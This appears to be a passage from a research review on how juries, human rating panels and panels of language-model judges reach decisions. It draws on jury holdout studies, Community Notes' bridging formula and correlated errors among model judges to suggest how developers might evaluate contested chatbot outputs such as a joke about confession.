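Thirty-three juries were unanimous on every claim, 16 ended with at least one holdout, and one hung. Of the 16 divided juries, eight had two holdouts who took much the same position, and five had a single holdout.

Jurors knew how many votes they needed and talked about it. In 37 juries, somebody mentioned the number before the jury reached a verdict, and in 12 this happened within the first ten minutes. These early mentions were twice as common in juries that ended with holdouts (6 of 16) as in unanimous ones (6 of 33). Thinking about the rule may discourage jurors from resolving their differences, or jurors may bring it up because they can already see that they disagree. A gap this large would also arise by chance about 17% of the time.

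Some of the recordings show how the rule affected a discussion. In one road-accident case, most jurors thought both drivers were partly at fault, while one blamed only the plaintiff. The presiding juror asked the bailiff whether the dissenter had to stay. The bailiff said yes, and the presiding juror told the dissenter, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." The dissenter spoke only occasionally after that. But when the others were dividing the blame, one acknowledged that the dissenter's argument had some merit.

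In another case, jurors were already signing a verdict against the plaintiff when the only juror who favored the plaintiff explained that position, citing medical evidence from just after the accident. Two others began to sound sympathetic to a modest award, but a fourth pointed out that they were already signing. The judge would also have awarded the plaintiff damages.

Not every jury used the rule in this way. One had seven votes for a small award and kept trying to persuade the eighth juror, who wanted a larger one. When she agreed, the others applauded. The argument that persuaded her was that insurance had already paid the plaintiff's medical bills, which the law told jurors to disregard. Nobody could have learned from the verdict that the jury had agreed for a reason it should not have used.

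The verdict form also made it easier to report agreement than disagreement. Only the presiding juror had to sign for a unanimous verdict, but every juror in the majority had to sign for a divided one. One presiding juror disagreed with the verdict but signed for the whole group anyway, saying that her vote made no difference. Official records would therefore overstate how often these juries agreed. A rating form can have the same fault if "acceptable" takes one click and "unacceptable" opens a box that the rater must fill in. Asking for a reason with either answer would remove the incentive to choose "acceptable" just to avoid the extra work.

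### The people who held out

If holdouts were careless or eccentric, outvoting them would do no harm. Diamond and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none. Holdouts did not differ significantly from other jurors in sex, race, age, education or occupation. They were as likely to have served before and to preside over the jury, and they spoke as much as anyone else. Nor did they consistently favour one side, since six cases had holdouts who wanted a result better for the defendant and six and a half had holdouts who wanted one better for the plaintiff. (The half comes from a trial with two plaintiffs.)

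All the holdouts gave reasons relevant to the case. They disagreed with the majority about whether somebody had behaved reasonably, what had caused an injury, or how serious it was. In all but one case, the dispute depended on which witnesses to believe. None of the holdouts relied on a false memory of the evidence.

The exception was a dispute about the law. A plaintiff had been injured at a site that the owner knew about but did not consider dangerous. The majority thought that the owner's belief settled the matter. The holdout replied, correctly, that under the judge's instruction what mattered was whether the site really was dangerous. The jurors stopped discussing the instruction once a vote showed that the majority had enough support for a verdict. If they had needed the holdout's vote, they might have asked the judge.

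An evaluator jury that decides by majority could lose a correct reading of the rubric in the same way. To address this without requiring unanimity, a developer could let any member send a question about the wording to whoever wrote the rubric, and keep the vote open until the answer arrives.

The judges' opinions also count against dismissing holdouts, because judges often agreed with them. While each jury deliberated, the judge wrote down the verdict he or she would have reached. In the divided cases, the judge agreed with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six, although in one of the six the judge agreed with the holdouts about only one of two plaintiffs. When the jury was unanimous, judges agreed with it about 80% of the time. These figures do not show that holdouts were right as often as majorities, since judges can be wrong too and cases that divide a jury are probably harder.

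The Arizona evidence suggests that when a rater often disagrees with colleagues, a developer should read the rater's reasons before acting on the disagreement, because the holdouts in those trials understood the case as well as the other jurors did. But paid raters are less motivated than jurors and some are careless, so a developer cannot assume that every dissenting rater understood the material as well as the others.

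### How jurors rated their deliberations

After the trial, the jurors rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Holdouts | Majority on divided juries | Members of unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the others | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Thoroughness in considering everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Holdouts' low ratings are unsurprising because they had lost. But majority members on divided juries also rated their deliberations as less thorough than members of unanimous juries did, though both groups got the verdict they voted for. The two groups found their cases about equally close and the evidence about equally easy. Diamond and colleagues see the majority members' lower ratings as a sign that the process itself was worse when juries stopped at six or seven votes.

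The recordings cannot establish that, because all 50 juries worked under the same rule. Juries may have become unanimous because their members were open-minded, or members may have thought one another open-minded because they ended up agreeing. Only a comparison with juries that had to be unanimous could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of agreement. The Massachusetts experiment randomly assigned juries to decision rules and found a similar difference in ratings, which makes the explanation more plausible.

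Refusals also weaken the sample. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but many lawyers and litigants refused, and the study included only 22% of the eligible trials. Although the mix of cases resembled the county's usual one, the refusals may have removed the most bitter disputes. The cameras could also have changed how jurors behaved. Diamond and colleagues doubt this, because jurors said things on tape that they would presumably not have wanted the parties to hear.

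Diamond and colleagues conclude that civil juries should have to be unanimous, partly because this would lead to few hung juries. Nearly a third of the Arizona juries ended with holdouts, but civil juries that had to be unanimous hung in only 0.8% of federal trials and 2.7% of trials in Delaware. Most holdouts would therefore probably have joined the majority, or won it over, if the law had required unanimity.

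For a contested output, the same figures are a reason to be cautious about requiring unanimity. It would remove most of the disagreement from the record, and the questionnaires from the four criminal courts suggest that some of it would continue in private. A court can accept this because it needs a verdict, but a developer who wants to know how users feel about jokes on confession would learn more from the eight separate opinions. Saltzburg suggested instructing jurors that they must hear everyone's views before returning a verdict. This would preserve much of what Diamond and colleagues value in unanimity without forcing members to agree.

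The recordings are more encouraging about whether ordinary people can apply written rules. In tests, mock jurors often understand only about half of a judge's instructions. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) found in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* that the same 50 juries paid substantial attention to their instructions and developed a reasonable grasp of most of the law. Legal jargon was not the main reason for their mistakes. A developer who tests raters individually on a rubric may therefore underestimate how well a panel will apply it after discussion, and rewriting the rubric in plainer words may not remove the remaining mistakes.

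### Jury pools that vary by chance

Differences between cases can make comparisons of real juries misleading. In court records from Portland, Oregon, juries of twelve seemed to take much longer to agree than juries of six, but the difference disappeared once researchers allowed for the severity of the crime, the complexity of the case and other factors, according to *Time to Reflect* (Boyce, 2021). This casts some doubt on the finding in Saks and Marti's meta-analysis that real juries of twelve deliberate longer.

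A natural experiment can avoid this problem. Researchers look for similar cases that chance has already assigned to different conditions, then compare the results as if they had assigned the cases themselves. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) applied this method to felony trials in Florida in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2012.

Researchers cannot simply compare juries with and without Black members, because lawyers help choose the jurors. If prosecutors try hardest to remove Black jurors when the evidence is thin, all-white juries will hear weaker cases, and their convictions will be hard to compare with those of other juries. Lawyers don't control the makeup of the jury pool, which varies from day to day, largely by chance, and is unrelated to the strength of the evidence in the case. Trials with all-white and mixed pools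 should therefore be alike on average in everything except the pool.

Anwar and colleagues found that juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, a gap that vanished when the pool had at least one Black member. They add that a simple comparison by the race of the seated jurors would have suggested a much smaller effect. They see a serious fairness problem in places where Black residents make up a small share of the pool. Anwar returned to the subject in *Unequal jury representation and its consequences* (2021).

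This is stronger evidence about verdicts than Sommers's experiment in Michigan, whose mock juries rarely convicted, but weaker evidence about how the effect arises. A Black member of the pool may join the jury and vote differently, or may change how white jurors behave, as in Michigan. Even a Black member of the pool who isn't seated can affect the jury, because a lawyer who challenges that person has one fewer challenge to use on someone else. We also can't tell from the gap's disappearance which verdicts were correct.

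Jury size affects how often a jury has no Black member. Boyce reports that in the civil trials behind *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, 28.1% of six-person juries and 2.1% of twelve-person juries had none. Random selection from a single population would leave about 8% of twelve-person juries without a Black member (0.281²), so part of the difference may come from where the larger juries sat or which cases they heard.

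Developers decide which raters see which outputs, so they can run an experiment themselves instead of waiting for chance to provide one. A developer could assign raters at random to several hundred jokes about religion and compare panels that happen to include a practising Catholic with panels that do not. If the members vote separately and know nothing about one another, the Catholic rater can affect the result only through their own vote. Having that rater on the panel may also change the other members' votes if they deliberate or know who else is on it, and the developer can measure by how much.

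## Human panels that judge online content and AI outputs

Researchers have studied panels of people who judge chatbot replies and social media posts. These studies are closer to the problem AI developers face than courtroom research is, although few of the panels deliberate and most judge text written by people.

### A hundred opinions on one chatbot reply

Most rating projects pay three to five people to judge each conversation, which is too few to tell whether a lone objector is careless or belongs to a group of users who would mostly object. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports enough ratings per conversation to look for such groups. The conversations came from an earlier project in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one part of the dataset, 173 raters in India and the United States produced 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations.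 For the other, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

The American raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, including whether it could cause harm, incited hatred or contained misinformation. The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

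A majority label discards most of this information. A reply that five of the 104 raters found unsafe gets the same "safe" label as one that fifty found unsafe, even if the fifty include nearly everyone from one group.

The raters' majority also disagreed with in-house safety experts, whose labels for the same 350 conversations differed from the majority's on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority labelled them safe, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts had also written the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy while the raters gave personal opinions. The disagreement therefore does not show that the experts were right. Staff who know a developer's behaviour specification could differ from users over the confession joke for the same reason.

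Aroyo and colleagues recruited similar numbers of raters from several racial groups to compare them. They report that some demographic traits affected judgments of safety more than others, and that people within each group also disagreed. The group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability, a type of statistic that usually corrects for chance agreement. But white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. The two measures can conflict because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities on most replies, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. On either measure, one Black or Latine rater on a small panel cannot represent a whole group.

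Some of the disagreement in DICES must come from mistakes, and Aroyo and colleagues say that separating these from sincere differences needs more work. Mistakes have a larger effect when a single "yes" marks a reply as unsafe. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to each of the 16 questions 2% of the time, and these slips are independent, the rater will call about 28% of harmless replies unsafe (1 − 0.98^16). To help tell mistakes from sincere differences, a developer could ask the same people about the same reply a few weeks later, since most slips would disappear and most value judgments would not. *SimBench* (2025) includes the 990 DICES conversations in a test of how well language models simulate people's answers.

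### Predicting the votes of a chosen jury

DICES preserves disagreement but leaves the developer to decide whose opinion should prevail. Developers often make that decision without noticing, by training a classifier on majority labels from whoever happened to do the rating. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method that makes the choice explicit. It has five steps:

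1. The developer starts with a dataset that records who gave each label, along with traits such as the person's age, race and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each of these annotators would label a new text. It uses the text, the annotator's groups and the annotator's own past labels, much as a film service predicts what one subscriber will enjoy.
3. The developer fills the seats on a jury by trait, for example by giving four of twelve seats to people who say religion is important to them.
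4. The software randomly draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts the score each would give the text, and averages the twelve scores.
5. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the main test, and takes the median of the jury averages as the verdict.

Taking the median limits the influence of an unusual jury. The software also reports how many of the sampled juries would have decided differently, and it can find the smallest change in jury membership that would reverse the verdict. If replacing one juror is enough, the result depends heavily on who was selected.

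Jury learning only predicts how jurors would vote. The jurors never see the new text or deliberate, so they cannot point out a missing fact or persuade each other. Evidence about holdouts and discussion therefore does not apply to jury learning.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which predicts the same score for everyone, was off from an individual's score by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about each individual reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came with the individual information, which fits the weak link between jurors' demographics and their votes in mock trials.

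The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for jury learning. Across 550 real groups of ten annotators, jury learning's predictions of each group's average score were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

Evaluations based on majority labels can overstate how well classifiers perform. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity task on which classifiers seem to score 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but score only 0.73 once the evaluation accounts for annotators outside the majority. *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (Gordon, 2023) combines jury learning with a method for correcting these inflated scores.

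Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to choose twelve-member juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original dataset, or about nine seats in twelve. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The comments whose classification changed were more divisive than the rest. Two annotators picked at random disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

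The comparison behind the 13.6% replaced the standard classifier with a model of individual annotators and changed the mix of people at the same time. A jury with the dataset's original mix might also have changed some decisions, so the figure does not measure the effect of the moderators' choices alone. A fairer test would run jury learning with both mixes and compare the results.

Most of the moderators wanted diversity or equal representation on the jury, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. They also weren't trying to represent the platform's users. A developer can defend a jury of this kind, but it would be inaccurate to describe its verdict as what users think.

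The available data also limit the choice of jurors. This dataset records whether religion is important to an annotator but not which religion, so a developer could not reserve seats for practising Catholics. Even with better data, somebody could deliberately select a biased jury, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up so that the people affected can challenge it.

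### Whether a jury repeats its own decisions

A developer can rerun a predicted jury any number of times, but people who deliberate twice remember the first discussion and might repeat their earlier decision just to appear consistent. To avoid this, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, had participants discuss cases online under pseudonyms and changed the names they saw for one another between discussions. The same people could therefore meet again without realising it, and the researchers could check whether they decided a similar case the same way.

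Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had suggested that juries would be erratic because a chance remark at the start can influence everything that follows. Combining people's opinions without deliberation produced less consistent decisions. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports 63% consistency for juries and 46% for groups whose members never met, from 259 online trials with 1,403 participants. The difference may be because a close vote can flip when one person changes their mind, while discussion usually moves a group away from an even split.

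Part of the juries' consistency came from polarisation, as discussion hardened the opinion that most members already held. The experiment tested whether the same panel would reach the same decision again, but developers need to know whether a different panel would agree. Suppose four of the six members on one panel initially accept the confession joke, while four of six on another reject it. If discussion hardens both majorities, the first panel will reliably accept such jokes and the second will reliably reject them. Each panel will look dependable, but users will get opposite decisions depending on which one the developer convened.

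This also explains why the result is consistent with the finding by Sunstein and colleagues that deliberation made juries' dollar awards less predictable. They compared awards, which have no upper limit, across different juries, while Hu and colleagues reconvened the same people. A developer should therefore run both tests, giving one panel two similar replies and giving two panels the same reply.

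When a dispute is about values, developers should be careful about which cases they treat as similar. A panel might accept a joke about confession and reject the same joke about a small, persecuted religion. One person would call that inconsistent, and another would say the targets differ in a way that matters. The developer should ask for the panel's reasons before counting such a pair as inconsistent.

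### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

If discussion strengthens whichever side starts ahead, a developer may want a decision rule that neither side can satisfy alone. The social network X uses such a rule for Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes separately. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

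X originally displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. A large group of like-minded raters could reach that share by itself. In February 2022, X switched to a formula that estimates each rater's outlook from past ratings, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

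predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Here μ is a general baseline, i_u is the rater's generosity and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's outlook, f_u, by the note's slant, f_n, so it is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. X's software chooses the values that best fit the ratings. The last term accounts for support that the raters' outlooks can explain, and the remaining support raises i_n. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets other conditions.

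Suppose a note has 100 raters, 90 with an outlook of −1 and 10 with an outlook of +1, and each rater's baseline (μ + i_u) is 0.3. If all 90 find the note helpful and all 10 do not, the ratings are 0.7 above the baseline on one side and 0.3 below it on the other. The helpfulness score is the midpoint, 0.2, so the note fails. If 90% of each side finds a second note helpful, each side's ratings average 0.6 above the baseline, and that note passes with a score of 0.6. Both notes have 90% support, so the old rule would have published both.

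A new Community Note has the status "Needs More Ratings" until enough raters with different outlooks agree that it is helpful or unhelpful, as *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that a published note can return to this status when new ratings arrive. The status is the nearest equivalent of a hung jury, and it is common. Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of proposed notes and that Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6%. Some of the unpublished notes on X were rated unhelpful, so the undecided share is below 91%.

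Many undecided notes have too few ratings rather than divided raters. To avoid publishing a note on the basis of a few ratings, the formula in effect adds about nine imaginary raters who find it no better than the baseline. If k real ratings are on average r above what the other terms predict, the score is roughly r × k/(k + 9). The second note in the example would therefore need at least 18 ratings to pass. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met X's other main conditions and found that about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

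A developer who copies the rule should therefore report unfinished panels separately from hung ones, because adding raters can complete an unfinished panel but may not resolve a hung one. Recruiting a fixed number of raters from each side for every output would avoid most unfinished panels.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The rule compares the evidence on eight measures, including support and opposition on each side. In a replay of past ratings, it recovered 75.4% of the notes X had published and added 35,945 others. Independent raters graded the additions about as highly as the notes that only X's rule had published. A developer could use earlier panel decisions as precedents in the same way, but this would also carry forward any past decisions that were too lenient.

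The switch to the new formula may have changed how people rate notes as well as which notes X publishes. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch and found that fewer notes received a verdict under the new formula. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held among people who contributed in both periods, so newcomers alone cannot explain it. X had told raters about the change, and some may have begun to look past their usual loyalties. But other events in 2022 could also have affected them, and the study had no control group.

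Requiring cross-group agreement is riskier for facts than for values, because one side can block a true statement by refusing to accept it. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the criticism that such rules may neglect verifiable but disputed claims. In October 2026, the company NewsGuard said that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it studied about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure alone does not show that disagreement caused Community Notes to miss those claims, since volunteers may not have proposed a note for every false post.

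A developer may want one side to be able to block a verdict on the confession joke, but the formula gives that power only to groups that line up with the main division among raters. In the example, the 10% on each side who rejected the second note could all have been practising Catholics. If Catholics are spread evenly across the political divide, the formula treats their shared objection as scattered dissent and the note passes. A developer should therefore check which division the ratings reveal. If a different division matters for the output, the developer could name the groups and require a minimum level of support in each.

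While a Community Note is undecided, X shows the post without it, so readers see what they would have seen anyway. A chatbot asked for a joke has no such neutral default, because it must either tell the joke or give some other reply.

### Whether people accept the decision

Users may reject a panel's decision because they distrust the panel or because they wanted a different result. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested these two influences together in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that divided opinion, each with a decision to remove the post or leave it up. The researchers chose each decision at random and randomly attributed it to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of Facebook users. Each participant saw all four processes once. Participants then answered five questions,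 such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers gave a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

Expert panels scored 1.7 points above juries and 1.8 above algorithms. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to score highest because juries are independent and democratic. At the end of the study, participants also compared the four processes directly.

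| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

Some participants named more than one process, so the columns do not all add up to 100%. Half of all participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but far fewer trusted it most, often because of doubts that it could understand context. In their written answers, 42% said in some form that groups of moderators were more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. However, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, and 26% that nobody would vet jurors properly.

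Agreement with the decision mattered far more than the process. Participants who most agreed with a decision gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who most disagreed, more than four times the gap between expert panels and juries. One of the five questions was about satisfaction with how the process had handled the decision, which builds some of this effect into the score, but analyzing each question separately gave similar results. As far as one can tell from a study of this size, the expert panel's advantage was about the same whether or not participants liked the outcome. Using an expert panel therefore made unwelcome decisions slightly more acceptable, but not nearly enough to cancel people's displeasure.

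The participants were bystanders reacting to one-sentence labels. They did not read a jury's reasons, see how it represented users or serve on one themselves, and doing any of these might have changed their opinion. The study was also about social media posts, so its results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

The worry about jurors' own opinions is a particular problem for a panel that represents users, because the panel exists to collect those opinions. A developer who announces that "a jury approved this joke" may make people think that twelve biased strangers decided a technical question. Publishing how the panel was chosen, what it was asked and how its members voted would be clearer.

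Pan and colleagues suggest combining the processes, for example by having experts write the guidelines, hear appeals or help a jury deliberate. For the confession joke, experts could check what the reply implies about the sacrament and whether the rubric is clear, and users could then judge whether the joke is acceptable. To find out whether people value this arrangement regardless of the outcome, the developer should ask them to rate it before and after they see the verdict. If the ratings fall only among people who wanted the other verdict, changing the procedure is unlikely to satisfy them.

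## Panels of language models that vote separately

Having people judge every reply is slow and expensive, so developers often use language models as judges instead. A single model judge has biases, such as favoring longer answers or the answer shown first. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Pat Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of smaller models from different companies. Each model scores an answer separately, and software averages the scores. On six datasets, such panels did better than a single large judge.

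Kohli objects that this research compared panels with the average individual judge, which is easy to beat because averaging cancels out each judge's quirks. Beating the panel's best member is harder. Suppose three independent judges are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, which is much better than the average judge's 70% but slightly worse than the best judge's 80%.

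### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli ran the harder test on nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to classify pairs of short sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A woman is asleep" contradicts "A woman is cooking" but leaves open whether she is at home. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. A third of the 1,000 pairs had strongly divided the labellers.

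Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task where judges choose the more likely of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two chatbot replies.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
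| Choice of explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choice of chatbot reply | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The judges' errors on the main task had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the figure of 2.18 effective votes. The panel beat its best member on that task by a margin that could easily be due to chance, and it lost to the best member on the other three tasks. The predictions for independent judges come from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own pattern of mistakes, including more mistakes on harder items, but makes them independently of the others. The real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction on the main task.

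Kohli could identify the best judge only because the answers were available. A developer without an answer key might choose the worst judge, which was right on 64.4% of the main set. A panel still offers some protection against a bad choice.

Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence of a correct label than it would have been if the models had erred independently. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. The first five models provided 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. Kohli also found that removing any one of six models slightly raised the panel's accuracy.

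Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 to about 0.39 for a pair of models. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

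Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy on labelled examples raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates the judges' reliability from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%, probably because it rates judges that share mistakes as reliable.

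Newer models than Kohli's have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested language models released in 2026 alongside Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong on criteria with graded levels, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. The researchers had expected such different designs to fail in different places. No panel that combined the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member.

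### Questions that divide people

Kohli counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority of the hundred people, which is a poor definition of error for contested outputs. On a few items the top two labels tied, for example with 49 votes each and two for the third label, so the label counted as correct depended on how the dataset's software broke the tie.

The models' shared errors often matched a large minority view. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch similarly found that, on the benchmarks where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors concerned items on which those people disagreed.

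However, divided opinion does not explain all of the correlation. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

If the panel's job is to represent users, a more useful test is whether the models split in the same proportions as people. Kohli compared the nine votes on each sentence pair with the hundred human labels. To match the human split, 19% of the panel's votes would have had to change on the pairs that divided people least, and 35% on the pairs that divided people most. Some mismatch is unavoidable with nine votes. If people split 50, 40 and 10 among the three labels, nine people drawn at random would miss that split by about 17% on average. The models missed by roughly twice as much on the most divisive pairs, apparently because they tended to settle on one answer where people did not.

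Kohli also reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the model panels. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred available. This method treats people as interchangeable, which removes whatever the members of a real panel would have in common across items, such as a shared education or way of reading instructions. A real panel might therefore be worth fewer votes.

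People disagree about these sentence pairs mostly because they interpret the words differently, but they disagree about the confession joke because of their values. The tests therefore do not measure how model panels behave on jokes about religion. They still give a developer good reason to doubt that acceptance by nine models is nine times as informative as acceptance by one, or that a unanimous vote means users agree.

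### When agreement identifies the right answer

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) seems to point the other way. Liu used agreement between models to choose among answers to maths and science problems. One model wrote twelve solutions to each problem. A panel made up of that model and three from other companies then solved the problem, each member once and without seeing the twelve solutions or the other members' work. Software chose the solution whose final answer matched those of the most panel members.

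Liu compared this method with trained reward models, which learn from labelled examples to score solutions. The table gives the share of problems for which each method chose a correct solution.

| Method | MATH-500 (maths) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer among the twelve | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Best of four trained reward models | 95.6% | 56.7% | 32.3% |
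| Agreement among four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice from the twelve | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The panel matched or beat every reward model without needing any training. Its leads over the strongest ones were small enough to be due to chance, and the AIME test had only 30 problems. A model that scored its own solutions did much worse than the panel, choosing correctly on 30.0% of the AIME problems.

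Greater independence between the models cannot explain the success, because the errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.47 in Liu's tests, higher than Kohli's 0.391. The difference is that a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both fail will often split their votes. If two of four models find the right answer and the other two make different mistakes, the right answer wins with two votes. On a form that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the same panel would be tied.

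Liu's mathematical model can show how much it matters that wrong answers are scattered. In the model, problems vary in difficulty, and the judges' errors are correlated because some problems are hard for all of them. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. On a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 73.6% of the time. If instead no two judges ever give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins whenever at least two judges find it, which happens 91.0% of the time. A majority of nine fully independent judges would be right 90.1% of the time on the yes-or-no question, so scattered wrong answers can make up for a great deal of shared difficulty.

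Liu also gives a formula for the mistakes that agreement cannot reveal. For M models, in its simplest form:

share of questions with unanimous wrong answers = s^M × (chance that all M models are wrong)

Here s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, so whenever all the models are wrong, they agree. In the example with nine judges, all nine are wrong on 4.2% of questions. If s were 0.5, they would agree on only about one in 500 of the questions they all got wrong.

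The results on different benchmarks fit this explanation. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time. Some of those errors came from shared conventions. In one chemistry problem, all four models reported the energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Models could also share conventions about religious humour, though Liu did not test this.

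Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated samples from one model and with reward models, whereas Kohli compared the panel with its best member. Liu acknowledges that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

A verdict on the confession joke has only two or three possible values, so the votes cannot spread across many answers as they do in maths, and there is no right answer for them to converge on. Liu's method could still help with the factual part of the evaluation. Before showing several models the joke, a developer could ask each of them what a priest may assign as penance, rather than whether the joke describes penance correctly. Mistaken models would then have more chances to contradict one another. Nobody has tested this on contested outputs.

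### Requiring every model to approve

A panel that accepts an answer only when all its members approve should let few mistakes through, but shared errors weaken this protection. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on SQL database queries. Six models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, such as finding the customers who had spent more than average, for a total of 492 queries. The researchers ran each query on ten test databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. The same six models then served as judges in every possible panel of one to six members.

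Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Larger panels approved fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. The best panels of two or three were only slightly better than the best single judge at telling correct queries from wrong ones. Three independent judges that each approved 60% of wrong queries would unanimously approve about 22%, a far bigger improvement than the panels showed. The judges therefore probably made many of the same mistakes.

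The choice of models on a panel mattered as much as the number. Panels that included weaker models tended to do worse. One weaker model could not distinguish its own correct queries from its wrong ones, although the strongest models judged their own work well. A developer should therefore test a panel on answers from the chatbot it will judge.

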